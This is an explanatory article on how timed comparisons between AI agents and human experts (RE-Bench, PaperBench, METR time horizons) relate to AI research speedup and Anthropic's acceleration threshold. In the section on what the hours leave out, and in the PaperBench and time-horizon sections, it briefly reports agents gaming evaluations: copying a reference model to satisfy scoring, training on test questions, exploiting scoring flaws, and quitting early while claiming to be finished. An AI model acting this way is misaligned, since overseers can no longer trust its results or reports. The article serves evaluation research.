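# Inferring research speedup from the time AI agents and human experts take on the same tasks

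## What a timed comparison measures and what "research speedup" means

AI laboratories and outside evaluators test AI agents on the work that goes into building AI, such as tuning a model or making its training code run faster. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, so it can carry out a task by itself by running code, editing files and sometimes using graphics processors (GPUs). Because a score alone means little to most readers, some testers also give the same task to skilled people and record how far they get and how long they take. These human scores or times are the human baseline, which testers compare with the agent's results.

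If an agent does in one hour what takes an expert five, the fivefold speedup is a ratio of hours spent on one task, up to one standard of quality. A result of this kind can't show whether research is going five times faster. How much more a researcher gets done in a working week and how much faster a laboratory's models improve are separate quantities, and either can be far from five.

### Two curves and two ratios

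A timed comparison has a task, a way of scoring it, a time budget (the hours that a contestant may spend), an agent and at least one expert. Take an invented case. The task is to improve the training code of a small image classifier that starts out labeling 40% of its test pictures correctly, and the score is the number of percentage points gained. The testers log how long each side takes to reach a given score:

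| Points gained | Agent | Expert | Expert's hours ÷ agent's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 minutes | 2 hours | 12 |
| 30 | 1 hour | 5 hours | 5 |
| 40 | 2 hours | 7 hours | 3.5 |
| 50 | 18 hours | 9 hours | 0.5 |

The score ratio is the agent's score divided by the expert's score at the same time budget. With a budget of two hours, the agent scores 40 points and the expert scores 10, so the score ratio is 4. The time ratio, shown in the last column of the table, is the number of hours the expert needs to reach a given score divided by the number the agent needs. It changes with the target score, so a summary such as "the agent takes one hour and the expert takes five" holds only for the 30-point row.

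If an agent scores 40 points in two hours and an expert scores 10, the score ratio is 4, but the agent isn't necessarily four times as fast. The time ratio at 40 points depends on how long the expert would take to reach that score, which a two-hour test doesn't measure. An expert who spent the two hours reading the code and finds the main fault soon afterwards might reach 40 points after two and a half hours, for a time ratio of 1.25. If the expert gets stuck and takes forty hours, the ratio is 20. The agent's lead at two hours shows only that the time ratio at its score is above 1.

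METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, sets out the general case. Write $s_H(t)$ for the expert's score after $t$ hours and $s_A(t)$ for the agent's. At a target score $s$,

$$\text{time ratio}(s) = \frac{s_H^{-1}(s)}{s_A^{-1}(s)}$$

where $s_H^{-1}(s)$ is the earliest hour at which the expert has reached $s$. (METR states the formula for spending of any kind, whether in money, tokens or time.) The ratio is the same at every target if one curve is the other stretched sideways, that is, if the agent always does in $t$ hours what the expert does in $kt$ hours. Then $s_A(t) = s_H(kt)$, the agent reaches any score in $1/k$ of the expert's time, and the time ratio is $k$ throughout.

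Even then, the score ratio need not equal $k$. If scores grow with the square root of the hours spent, an agent that is sixteen times as fast scores only four times as high with the same time budget. If they grow with the square of the hours, an agent that is twice as fast scores four times as high. The score ratio equals $k$ when scores are proportional to time.

The score ratio also depends on where the scale begins. If the testers in the example had recorded accuracy instead of points gained, the two-hour results would be 80% for the agent and 50% for the expert, and the ratio would drop from 4 to 1.6. The time ratio would stay the same, because each side would still reach any given accuracy at the same hour. This is a good reason to prefer the time ratio, but it exists only for results that both sides reach. If the agent had stalled at 45 points, the last row of the table would have no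 time ratio. This happens because agents tend to lead at small budgets and fall behind at large ones. The budget at which the two do equally well is the crossover budget, which lies between the seventh and ninth hours in the example.

Testers seldom publish the expert's whole curve of score against time. As METR notes in a companion piece, most good benchmarks of AI research skill come with no human baseline, or with a single score at 8 or 40 hours. One point is enough to tell whether the agent passed. If the agent matched the eight-hour score in one hour, a reader may infer a time ratio of 8, but only for that score, and only if the expert was still improving at the end. If the expert reached that score at hour five and then stopped improving, the ratio is only 5.

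The comparison also depends on how the tester counts hours. Three copies of an agent working in parallel for two hours use two hours of clock time and six hours of agent time, and a tester could reasonably report either figure. METR recommends telling both agents and humans their budget in advance, because a person who expects to work for a week will plan differently from one who expects a day, though it does not know how large the effect is in practice.

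### A score that is itself a speedup

On some tasks, "speedup" refers to the score itself. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible on eight GPUs of a fixed type. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2. When METR credits people with a 33-fold speedup over 2024–2026, it means that training takes about a thirty-third as long. This figure doesn't measure how long people worked or whether their work got faster over that period.

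The two senses can even give opposite results. METR had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work on a March 2026 version of the speedrun code that trained in 85.56 seconds. After re-checking the agent's final solution, METR credited it with a gain of about 1.5%, a tiny speedup of the program. But METR also estimated, with much uncertainty, that each further 1% takes a skilled contributor around 16 hours, so the same gain represents about 24 hours of expert work. A time ratio would divide those 24 hours by the agent's own hours. METR's runs lasted up to five days, and if the agent needed all five, the ratio is 0.2.

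The opposite confusion also occurs. A "5×" in a table of results may refer to a program that now runs five times as fast, an improvement an expert might have made in an afternoon.

### From one task to a researcher's week and a laboratory's year

The workplace multiplier is the amount of valued work a researcher gets done per hour with AI, divided by the amount without it. Suppose jobs like the earlier image classifier, done to the 30-point standard, fill ten of a researcher's forty weekly hours, and the agent does them in two hours. If the researcher waits for the agent and otherwise works as before, the same week's work takes 32 hours, so the workplace multiplier is 40/32, or 1.25. This calculation leaves out the time spent writing instructions and checking the agent's work, as well as anything useful the researcher does while the agent runs.

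The definition includes the word "valued" because AI plainly increases how much code people produce, and METR cautions that code output is difficult to translate into research productivity.

The progress multiplier is how much faster a laboratory's models improve than they would without AI's help. Researchers' output is only one of the things that drive improvement, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, illustrates the difference with an example. In a normal year, the computing power for training grows threefold and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which gives an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

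If AI speeds up only the work on algorithms while computing power still grows threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold in the year to bring the total to 81. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress, so algorithmic work must go three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast. The researchers in the example produce only 1.25 times their usual output. Even on the generous assumption that algorithmic progress rises in proportion to output, they make 1.25 years of algorithmic progress in one year. Together with the usual year of growth in computing power, that gives the laboratory 2.25 threefold steps instead of 2, a progress multiplier of 1.125. The same invented agent has now produced a score ratio of 4, a time ratio of 5, a workplace multiplier of 1.25 and a progress multiplier of 1.125, any of which could carelessly be called the speedup.

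A progress multiplier is also the hardest of these to observe, because it compares a laboratory's progress with what it would have been without AI. The laboratory's models may be improving faster than they did last year because it hired more people or bought more hardware, so measuring the multiplier requires estimating how much of the change is due to AI.

### Why safety policies refer to acceleration

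People still want an estimate of research speedup because decisions about safety depend on the pace of research. Developers' safety policies treat AI-driven acceleration as a sign that stronger precautions are due. Proposals to slow AI development also depend on it. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Measuring the pace of research directly takes a long time and privileged access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview staff, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that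 METR had found most informative. Public trends in model scores also lag behind research, since the research behind a model is over by the time anyone can test it. A timed test needs only a task, a few experts and some GPUs, and it can be finished in days.

Anthropic's threshold shows what such a test would have to be a proxy for. Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 8, 2026, gives two ways to meet it. The first is that the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress in aggregate AI capabilities at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. Automation of research or engineering,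 rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues.

Anthropic's standard was less precise at first. In February 2026, the company described compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either progress in capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and in April the company specified capabilities, according to the change log in Anthropic (2026). A footnote in the current version adds that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. The standard is therefore close to a progress multiplier of 2, though a laboratory could meet it with a smaller multiplier because AI has to account for only a substantial part of the doubling.

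Even Anthropic, which wrote the threshold, has found it hard to apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10, 2026 that it had determined the threshold was met, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the document on tests and risks that accompanies a release), the company had written that it did not think that model met the threshold, but that it was uncertain. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July already met it.

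Timed comparisons bear more directly on the replacement route, where the issue is whether agents can match people at a given cost. METR notes that if agents beat people at every level of spending, on every kind of work in frontier AI research, that would count as automated AI research under many developers' policies. This is hard to demonstrate with a benchmark, which can include only tasks with a score. METR points out that many parts of AI research don't consist of improving a metric chosen in advance.

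## Agents and experts given the same number of hours

Two benchmarks, METR's RE-Bench (released in November 2024) and OpenAI's PaperBench (April 2025), tracked how AI agents and human experts scored over time on the same machine learning tasks. On both, agents were ahead in the first hours and experts were ahead by the end. The models tested are several generations old and their scores are outdated, but METR still cited both benchmarks in July 2026 as its evidence for this crossover.

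### RE-Bench

RE-Bench has seven tasks. Neev Parikh, one of the METR researchers behind it, described them in a podcast interview of December 2024, The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*:

- making a GPU kernel (low-level code for a single calculation) run faster;
- making a script that fine-tunes a language model run faster without changing what it does;
- predicting the best settings for a language model, and how well it will perform, after training only models that use at most a fifth as much computation;
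- building a language model without division, exponentiation and several other standard operations;
- repairing a language model whose table of word representations someone has scrambled, with the help of a smaller, intact model;
- training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to answer questions better, with a larger model as the judge;
- writing prompts and supporting code that get GPT-3.5 to solve competition programming problems in the language Rust.

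Parikh conceded that some of these tasks are contrived, since no laboratory has to do without division. But he thought the prediction task was close to what leading laboratories do all the time, because they can't afford to repeat their largest training runs.

The experts were people METR knew professionally, doctoral students from strong programs, and applicants for METR's engineering jobs who had passed earlier rounds. METR matched each person to a task that suited their background, usually only one, and gave them eight hours, most often in one stretch. They made 71 attempts in total, about ten per task. They could search the web and use language models such as ChatGPT, so the human baseline is the work of experts using the AI tools of 2024. Parikh didn't consider them the best in the world, because some of the strongest engineers work at leading laboratories and METR couldn't recruit them.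 He expected agents to rank lower against those engineers.

Running time, prediction error and win rate have no common unit, so METR gave the starting code a score of 0 on every task and a reference solution a score of 1. The task's designer wrote the reference solution, generally over a few days or a week. The scale between the two is roughly linear, so if the designer halved a program's running time, a contestant who cuts it by a quarter scores about 0.5. A particularly skilled contestant can score above 1. METR also made sure every task had some easy gains, so that short attempts would score above 0. As a result, going from 0 to 0.2 takes much less work than going from 0.8 to 1, and an agent with half an expert's score has usually done less than half the expert's work.

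According to Parikh, the experts achieved little in the first two hours, which they spent reading about the problem and trying to understand it. Agents wrote a first solution within minutes and could make some progress within a quarter of an hour. After half an hour, their average scores were between 0 and about 0.2. But when both had eight hours, the agents ranked between the 10th and 40th percentiles of the experts, so the crossover budget of the late-2024 models was less than eight hours. On the kernel task, however, OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the best solution of any contestant, human or AI.

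The time ratio falls sharply along these curves, with agents faster than experts at low scores and slower at high ones. Parikh's account suggests that agents scored higher in half an hour than experts did in two hours, which would put the ratio above 4 at the agents' half-hour score. At the score experts reached in eight hours, the ratio was below 1/8, because agents given 64 hours still fell slightly short of it.

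### Restarting instead of working longer

For RE-Bench budgets above eight hours, METR used a method called best-of-k, so no agent or expert worked on a task for 64 hours at a stretch. Each made k separate attempts, all from the original starting code, and the best one determined the score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with half-hour attempts and o1-preview with two-hour attempts. With half-hour attempts, a budget of 8 hours allows 16 attempts and a budget of 64 hours allows 128. The time spent on every attempt counts toward the budget, because nobody can tell which attempt is best without making them all.

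METR estimated the experts' scores beyond eight hours with the same method, using different people in place of repeated runs. For 16 hours, it randomly drew two of the people who had tried the task, kept the better score, repeated this many times and took the average. The 64-hour figure is the average best score among eight people.

Restarting has limited returns, as a simple model shows. Suppose an agent's half-hour scores range evenly from 0 to 0.4. The expected best of k attempts is then

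$$0.4 \times \frac{k}{k+1}$$

This gives an expected best score of 0.2 for one attempt, 0.376 for 16 and 0.397 for 128. Going from 8 hours to 64 adds only 0.02, and no number of attempts gets past 0.4. If a few attempts are far better than the rest, the best score keeps growing, but slowly. With exponentially distributed scores of mean m, the expected best of k attempts is m(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k). Each doubling of the budget then adds about 0.7m, whether it takes four more hours or 32. METR's agent curves looked much like this, forming roughly straight lines when time was plotted on a log scale.

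The agent starts its sixteenth attempt from the same code as its first and remembers nothing of the previous fifteen, whereas a person in the eighth hour has seven hours of experience with the problem. Part of the agents' deficit at long time budgets may therefore come from how METR constructed those budgets. Parikh told The Cognitive Revolution that it seemed silly to throw away each attempt, and that an agent could carry what it had learned into the next.

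METR also gave agents a single eight-hour run, but they tended to get stuck repeating their initial approach. All the 2024 models it tested did much better when it took the best of sixteen fresh starts (best-of-k). METR put only limited effort into finding a better method, and it expected that others could get much higher scores from the same models.

The method also limits the human results. One expert with 64 hours would presumably get further than the best of eight people who each start over, because the one expert keeps what they have learned. Both curves are therefore probably too low above eight hours, and readers can't use the gap between them to compare a week of an agent's work with a week of an expert's.

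Best-of-k also relies on conditions that are uncommon outside a benchmark. RE-Bench contestants could check their score at any time, so an agent could tell which of its attempts was best. METR could also wipe the workspace and start again, but a researcher who has used a month's allotment of GPU time on a failed training run can't get that time back.

### PaperBench

PaperBench tasks are longer, and contestants don't see a score as they work. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave each contestant a published machine learning paper and some clarifications from its authors. The contestant has to reproduce the paper's results by writing all the code from scratch, without looking at the authors' code, and hand in a script that runs the experiments. The testers run the script on a fresh machine, which keeps contestants from simply typing in the expected results. The 20 papers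 come from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main conferences in the field.

Each paper has a rubric, which took several weeks to write. Two research engineers drafted it and one of the paper's authors checked it. It breaks the paper down into smaller and smaller requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. One requirement for a reinforcement learning paper, for example, is that the code sorts the reward signal into 32 bins in a particular way. Each requirement concerns whether the code looks correct, whether it runs, or whether its results match the paper's. The 20 papers have 8,316 requirements in total, and a submission's score is the weighted share of its paper's requirements that it meets.

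People needed tens of hours to mark a single submission, so the testers used a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, as the judge. It was right about 83% of the time on submissions that people had also marked. The weights reflect how important a requirement is to the paper, not how hard it is to meet, so a score of 40% doesn't mean a contestant has done 40% of the work.

For the human baseline, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a doctorate in machine learning or were working toward one, and collected three attempts at each of four papers. Participants worked on the papers they felt most confident about, usually with the same type of GPU as the agents, and could use AI assistants. They worked part-time for up to four weeks. After the first week, the testers graded all three attempts at a paper and let only the best one continue. Participants recorded their hours on timesheets,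 and nights when an experiment ran unattended counted as working time.

The testers ran o1, the successor to o1-preview, for 36 hours and marked its work after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours. It was ahead of the experts at first, but its score hardly rose after the first hour. The experts' scores were slow to rise, perhaps because they were still digesting the paper, but they moved ahead after 24 hours. One of the four human attempts stopped at that point, so the final comparison covers three papers, on which the experts scored 41.4% after 48 hours and o1 scored 26.6%.

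The plateau also appeared across all 20 papers, where o1 scored 24.4% with 12 hours and 26.0% with 36. In *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), researchers tested agents on a code-only version of PaperBench and stopped some after an hour because longer runs brought little improvement. The scripts that agents submitted for the full benchmark ran for only 5.5 minutes on average, although the testers allowed 12 hours, which suggests that the agents attempted few of the larger experiments. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, see the same plateau in RE-Bench's curves and attribute it to agents finding only the improvements within their ability.

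If o1 had most of its score after one hour and the experts needed about 24 hours to pass it, the experts may have taken up to 20 times as long as o1 to reach that score. There is no time ratio at the experts' final score, because o1 never reached it.

Starace and colleagues counted hours in a way that favors the experts. They reported the best of three human attempts and counted only that attempt's hours, but averaged three runs for o1. Under METR's rules for RE-Bench, the experts' budget would have included the hours of all three human attempts. A typical expert would have overtaken o1 later than the best of three did.

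o1's score depended heavily on its instructions. In the standard set-up, agents could stop at any time, and all models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often quit early, claiming that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. The testers then removed the option to stop and told the agents to take one step at a time. With the same 12-hour limit, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. Giving agents and experts the same number of hours therefore doesn't guarantee that both use all of their time, or use it well.

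### Newer agents, the same experts

Agents have improved a great deal on the RE-Bench tasks since 2024. In April 2025 METR reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had impressive AI research skills on a subset of them, and noted that the agent gets accurate feedback on its performance in these tasks. OpenAI's o3 did worse than other models that month, but in a test of only five tasks, which is too few to read much into, as a commenter pointed out in the forum discussion *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time*.

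Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page compiles newer results from run logs METR has published. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 45% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 62%, and Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, passed 97%.

These pass rates use a pass mark that METR bases on human results, and they don't measure how far above the mark an agent finished or how many hours it needed. Still, a model that nearly always passes probably has a longer crossover budget on these tasks than the models of 2024 had, possibly longer than eight hours. Nobody can locate it with the existing data, because the experts stopped at eight hours. Some of the improvement may also come from newer models having seen solutions in their training data, since METR published the transcripts of its agents' early runs.

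Agents have improved less on PaperBench, and the human baseline is still the one from 2025. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on all 20 papers with a budget of 24 hours. The agents included GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and AiScientist, a system of several cooperating agents that Chen and colleagues designed and ran with the model GLM-5.

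| Contestant | Papers | Hours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, best of three attempts | 3 | 48 | 41.4% |
| o1 | the same 3 | up to 36 | 26.6% |
| o1 | all 20 | 36 | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | all 20 | 24 | 29.5% |
| GLM-5 in AiScientist | all 20 | 24 | 33.7% |

Comparing the last row with the first doesn't establish that experts are still ahead. GPT-5.5's scores on individual papers run from 1.5% to 57%, so an average over three papers can be far from the average over all 20. Chen and colleagues also used a different judge, GPT-5.4, which may be stricter or more lenient than o3-mini. Whether the crossover budget on PaperBench has moved beyond 24 hours is unknown, and finding out would require experts and current agents to replicate the same papers under the same judge.

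AiScientist also provides evidence on how much an agent loses by restarting. Its agents write their plans, logs, results and diagnoses of failures to shared files, which later steps start from. When Chen and colleagues removed these files, the PaperBench score dropped by 6.4 points. On a set of tasks from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions, the share on which the system earned a medal dropped by almost 32 percentage points. Most of the loss came in the later rounds of work. On one Kaggle task, the complete system ran 74 cycles of experiments in 23 hours and was still finding improvements well after o1 had leveled off on PaperBench. The tasks are different, so this is only suggestive, but it supports the suspicion that the way testers set up the agents caused part of the flattening in the earlier studies.

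The Kaggle tasks, which come from the MLE-Bench benchmark, do allow a comparison with humans through medals. AiScientist earned a medal on 82% of them, compared with 68% for GPT-5.5 in Codex. But Kaggle entrants can work for as long as they like before a competition closes, so a medal doesn't correspond to a fixed number of human hours.

*PostTrainBench* (2026), now a common test of agents' research skills, similarly lacks scores from people working under the agents' time limit. Agents had ten hours and one GPU to turn a raw language model into one that does well on a given test. They had no starter code or human help, according to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* results page. The best agent averaged 23.2%, while the official versions of the same models, which their developers had trained to follow instructions, averaged 51.1%. Agents were well behind professional teams, but these results don't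 give a time ratio or a score ratio because the developers' teams had no ten-hour limit. Later studies using the benchmark have mostly compared agents with each other. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026), for example, keeps the ten-hour limit and compares a new agent with twelve others but no people.

Developers' own tests tend to compare models with humans, but without plotting how performance changes with time. METR notes that the system cards for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 report whether the model passed thresholds that the developers derived from human working times. METR still lists only RE-Bench and PaperBench as benchmarks that plot both people and agents across a range of time budgets. In November 2026, METR wrote that models' abilities in AI research are rising quickly and becoming harder to measure.

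### What the hours leave out

Comparing agents and experts at equal hours can show which gets further by a given hour on a well-defined task, if both have the same tools and rules. But the agent's hours don't include everything needed to get the work done.

Before an agent or expert could start, a METR researcher had to choose a problem, write the starting code, work out how to score solutions and spend days on a reference solution. Each PaperBench rubric took weeks to create. The hours given to agents and experts don't include this preparation, but a researcher has to do some of it before handing a task to an agent at work.

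Checking agents' work takes time as well. On the fine-tuning task in RE-Bench, one agent proposed to skip the training, copy the reference model and change a few of its weights at random, which would have met the scoring criteria in almost no time. Parikh said that a human reviewer would see through this, but the review itself takes time. Agents on *PostTrainBench* sometimes trained on the test questions or downloaded a model that someone else had already trained. Even honest work may need more attention than its score suggests. In August 2025 METR reported that AI systems often write code that scores well but isn't ready for use because of poor testing, formatting or quality.

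The early hours of the curves also overstate agents' advantage, because an expert who is new to a task spends the first two hours learning how the code works. A researcher at a laboratory usually knows their own code already and would lose much less time at the start, so an agent's lead over a newcomer is probably bigger than its lead over the researcher whose work it would take on.

Seven tasks are also a small sample of AI research, as Parikh acknowledged to The Cognitive Revolution. Most of them suit repeated attempts, and he wasn't sure how many real research tasks do.

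A human baseline collected today would be harder to interpret than one from 2024. Both studies let experts use AI assistants, which at the time helped with pieces of code. An expert with the same freedom now could give the whole task to an agent for the first hour and continue from its result, so the human curve would include the agent's early lead. If the testers banned such tools, they would be timing people who work in a way that few AI researchers still do.

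## Grading agents by the hours a task takes a person

RE-Bench and PaperBench give agents and experts the same number of hours and compare how far each gets. Testers can instead time only the people and check whether the agent finishes the task. The human hours then measure how hard the task is, and the result doesn't include how long the agent took.

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the number of hours a skilled person needs. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the idea when models already beat experts on most exam-style problems but couldn't carry out substantial projects by themselves. Exam questions are short, so exam scores gave little idea of how a model would do on longer work, and METR instead ranked tasks by how long they take people.

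### From human hours to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation, which starts with how long people take to do the tasks. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. Some of the tasks come from RE-Bench, but most are other programming and security problems that a computer can grade.

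A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If one expert takes 2 hours and another takes 8, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8), or 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5.

METR then runs the agent six times on each task, with limits on time and on how much text the model may produce, and each run passes or fails. Agents sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, so software flags suspicious runs and several people review them.

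Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human length of the task. If $t$ is that length, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ and $\beta$ are the two numbers that METR adjusts until the curve fits the agent's results. At $t = h$ the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

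The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives a 0.8 chance of success, which works out to $h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of 4 hours if $\beta$ is 1, or 8 hours if $\beta$ is 2. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

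An agent's 50% success rate at its time horizon is an average across tasks, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to the horizon it had estimated for OpenAI's GPT-5 at the time. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

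The values below are from the version of the test suite that METR released in January 2026. Most come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February, is as reported in the newsletter Understanding AI.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
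| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The January figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are therefore probably a little high, but the error is small compared with the intervals.

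The growth from model to model is much larger than either. In the January data, the 50% horizon doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023, and every 89 days among those released since 2024. Over the whole period since 2019, it doubled about every seven months.

The intervals widen toward the bottom of the table because METR is running out of tasks that the best models fail. To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails, and only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January suite would take a person eight hours or more. A few lucky or unlucky results on those 31 can move the estimate by many hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

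The choice of tasks also affects a model's measured horizon. Between the first suite and the January suite, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. As a result, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though the models hadn't changed.

### What a 16-hour horizon leaves out

A 16-hour time horizon doesn't measure how long an agent takes or how much time it saves a researcher. METR gets questions about this often enough that it answers them on its page. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the METR researchers behind the measure, begins with the same topic.

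Two agents can have the same horizon even if one finishes a 16-hour task in ten minutes and the other needs two days, as long as both succeed equally often and stay within the limits of the test. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. It doesn't publish exact times, because they vary greatly with the company that hosts the model and with the agent's set-up. This comparison also leaves out failed attempts, so it doesn't count the time a user loses when an agent works for three hours and fails.

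The time an agent saves a researcher depends on how long the researcher spends giving instructions and checking the work, which METR doesn't try to measure, and on whether the work comes in self-contained pieces. METR's tasks are well specified and a computer can score them. Most jobs involve other people and results that a computer can't score, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

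An agent's time horizon alone doesn't determine how much time it saves. METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times. An agent with a one-hour horizon could save a laboratory hundreds of hours on those problems. An agent with a 16-hour horizon might save nothing in a week that researchers spend deciding what to try next.

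An agent's horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

### How reliable the human clock is

Like the RE-Bench experts, the people METR timed were good at their jobs but new to the task, so METR thinks its human times are probably too long. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

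Comparing an agent with newcomers can make its speedup look much larger than it would be at work. Suppose an agent fixes a fault in a program in one hour. A newcomer needs six hours, four to learn how the program works and two to make the repair. The program's maintainer needs only the two hours for the repair. The time ratio is 6 against the newcomer and 2 against the maintainer, although the agent's performance is the same.

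Overestimating human times also inflates the time horizon. If every human time in the suite is three times what someone familiar with the project would need, the horizon comes out three times too long, so a 16-hour horizon would correspond to tasks that take an insider a little over five hours. METR's machine learning and cybersecurity contractors have less experience than its software contractors, so the overestimate could be larger on the tasks closest to AI research.

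METR's rule of counting only successful attempts works in the other direction. If four experts would need 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours to finish a task, the geometric mean of their times is about 11.3 hours. But if the testers stop everyone after eight hours, only the two fastest succeed, and the geometric mean of their times is about 5.7 hours. The task then looks half as long as it is, and an agent that completes it gets too little credit.

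ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to see how much these choices matter. Taking account of failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. METR treats each task's human time as exact, so its intervals reflect the sample of tasks and runs but not the uncertainty in the human times. Including that uncertainty widened the intervals by only 14%. A much larger risk is that the people METR hired were systematically fast or slow. An error as large as the differences between individuals would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which for Claude Opus 4.5 means a range from about 2 hours 20 minutes to more than 12 hours.

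The doubling time changed far less, by under 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because if all the human times are twice too long, every model's horizon doubles and the growth from one model to the next stays the same.

The trend would be wrong only if the error changed with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests this could happen if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, and asks METR for the data to check. Suppose the horizon truly rose from 1 hour to 8 in a year, which is three doublings, but the people timed on the longest tasks were twice as fast as the rest. The measured horizon would rise from 1 hour to 4, which is two doublings, and the measured doubling time would be six months instead of four.

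Human times are least reliable for the longest tasks, which now matter most because the horizons of the newest models depend mainly on them. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in the January suite that last eight hours or more, and it relied on estimates for the other 26. The earlier suite had six long tasks with measured times, so METR doubled the number of long tasks without timing more people on them.

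Nathan Witkin draws harsher conclusions in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. He argues that the benchmark has so many methodological shortcomings that it's hard to name anything of substance it shows, and that it is almost no help in judging whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. The second point is close to METR's own position, since its page gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can automate all jobs. The first goes too far. ErnestScribbler's results are a good reason to distrust any single horizon as a number of hours, but they also show that horizons still grow across models when the human data is treated quite differently. To explain away a rise from 3.5 minutes to several hours, the human times would have to be off by a factor of nearly 100.

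It is harder to settle whether growth on METR's tasks carries over to work inside a laboratory. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares estimates based on METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, he finds that the METR-based horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap comes from extrapolation, because METR's suite can't measure the newest models and Naam relies on forecasts that extend its results. But some of it appears without any extrapolation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents had a 35% success rate on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, which is low given that METR's horizon for the best models was already above 12 hours.

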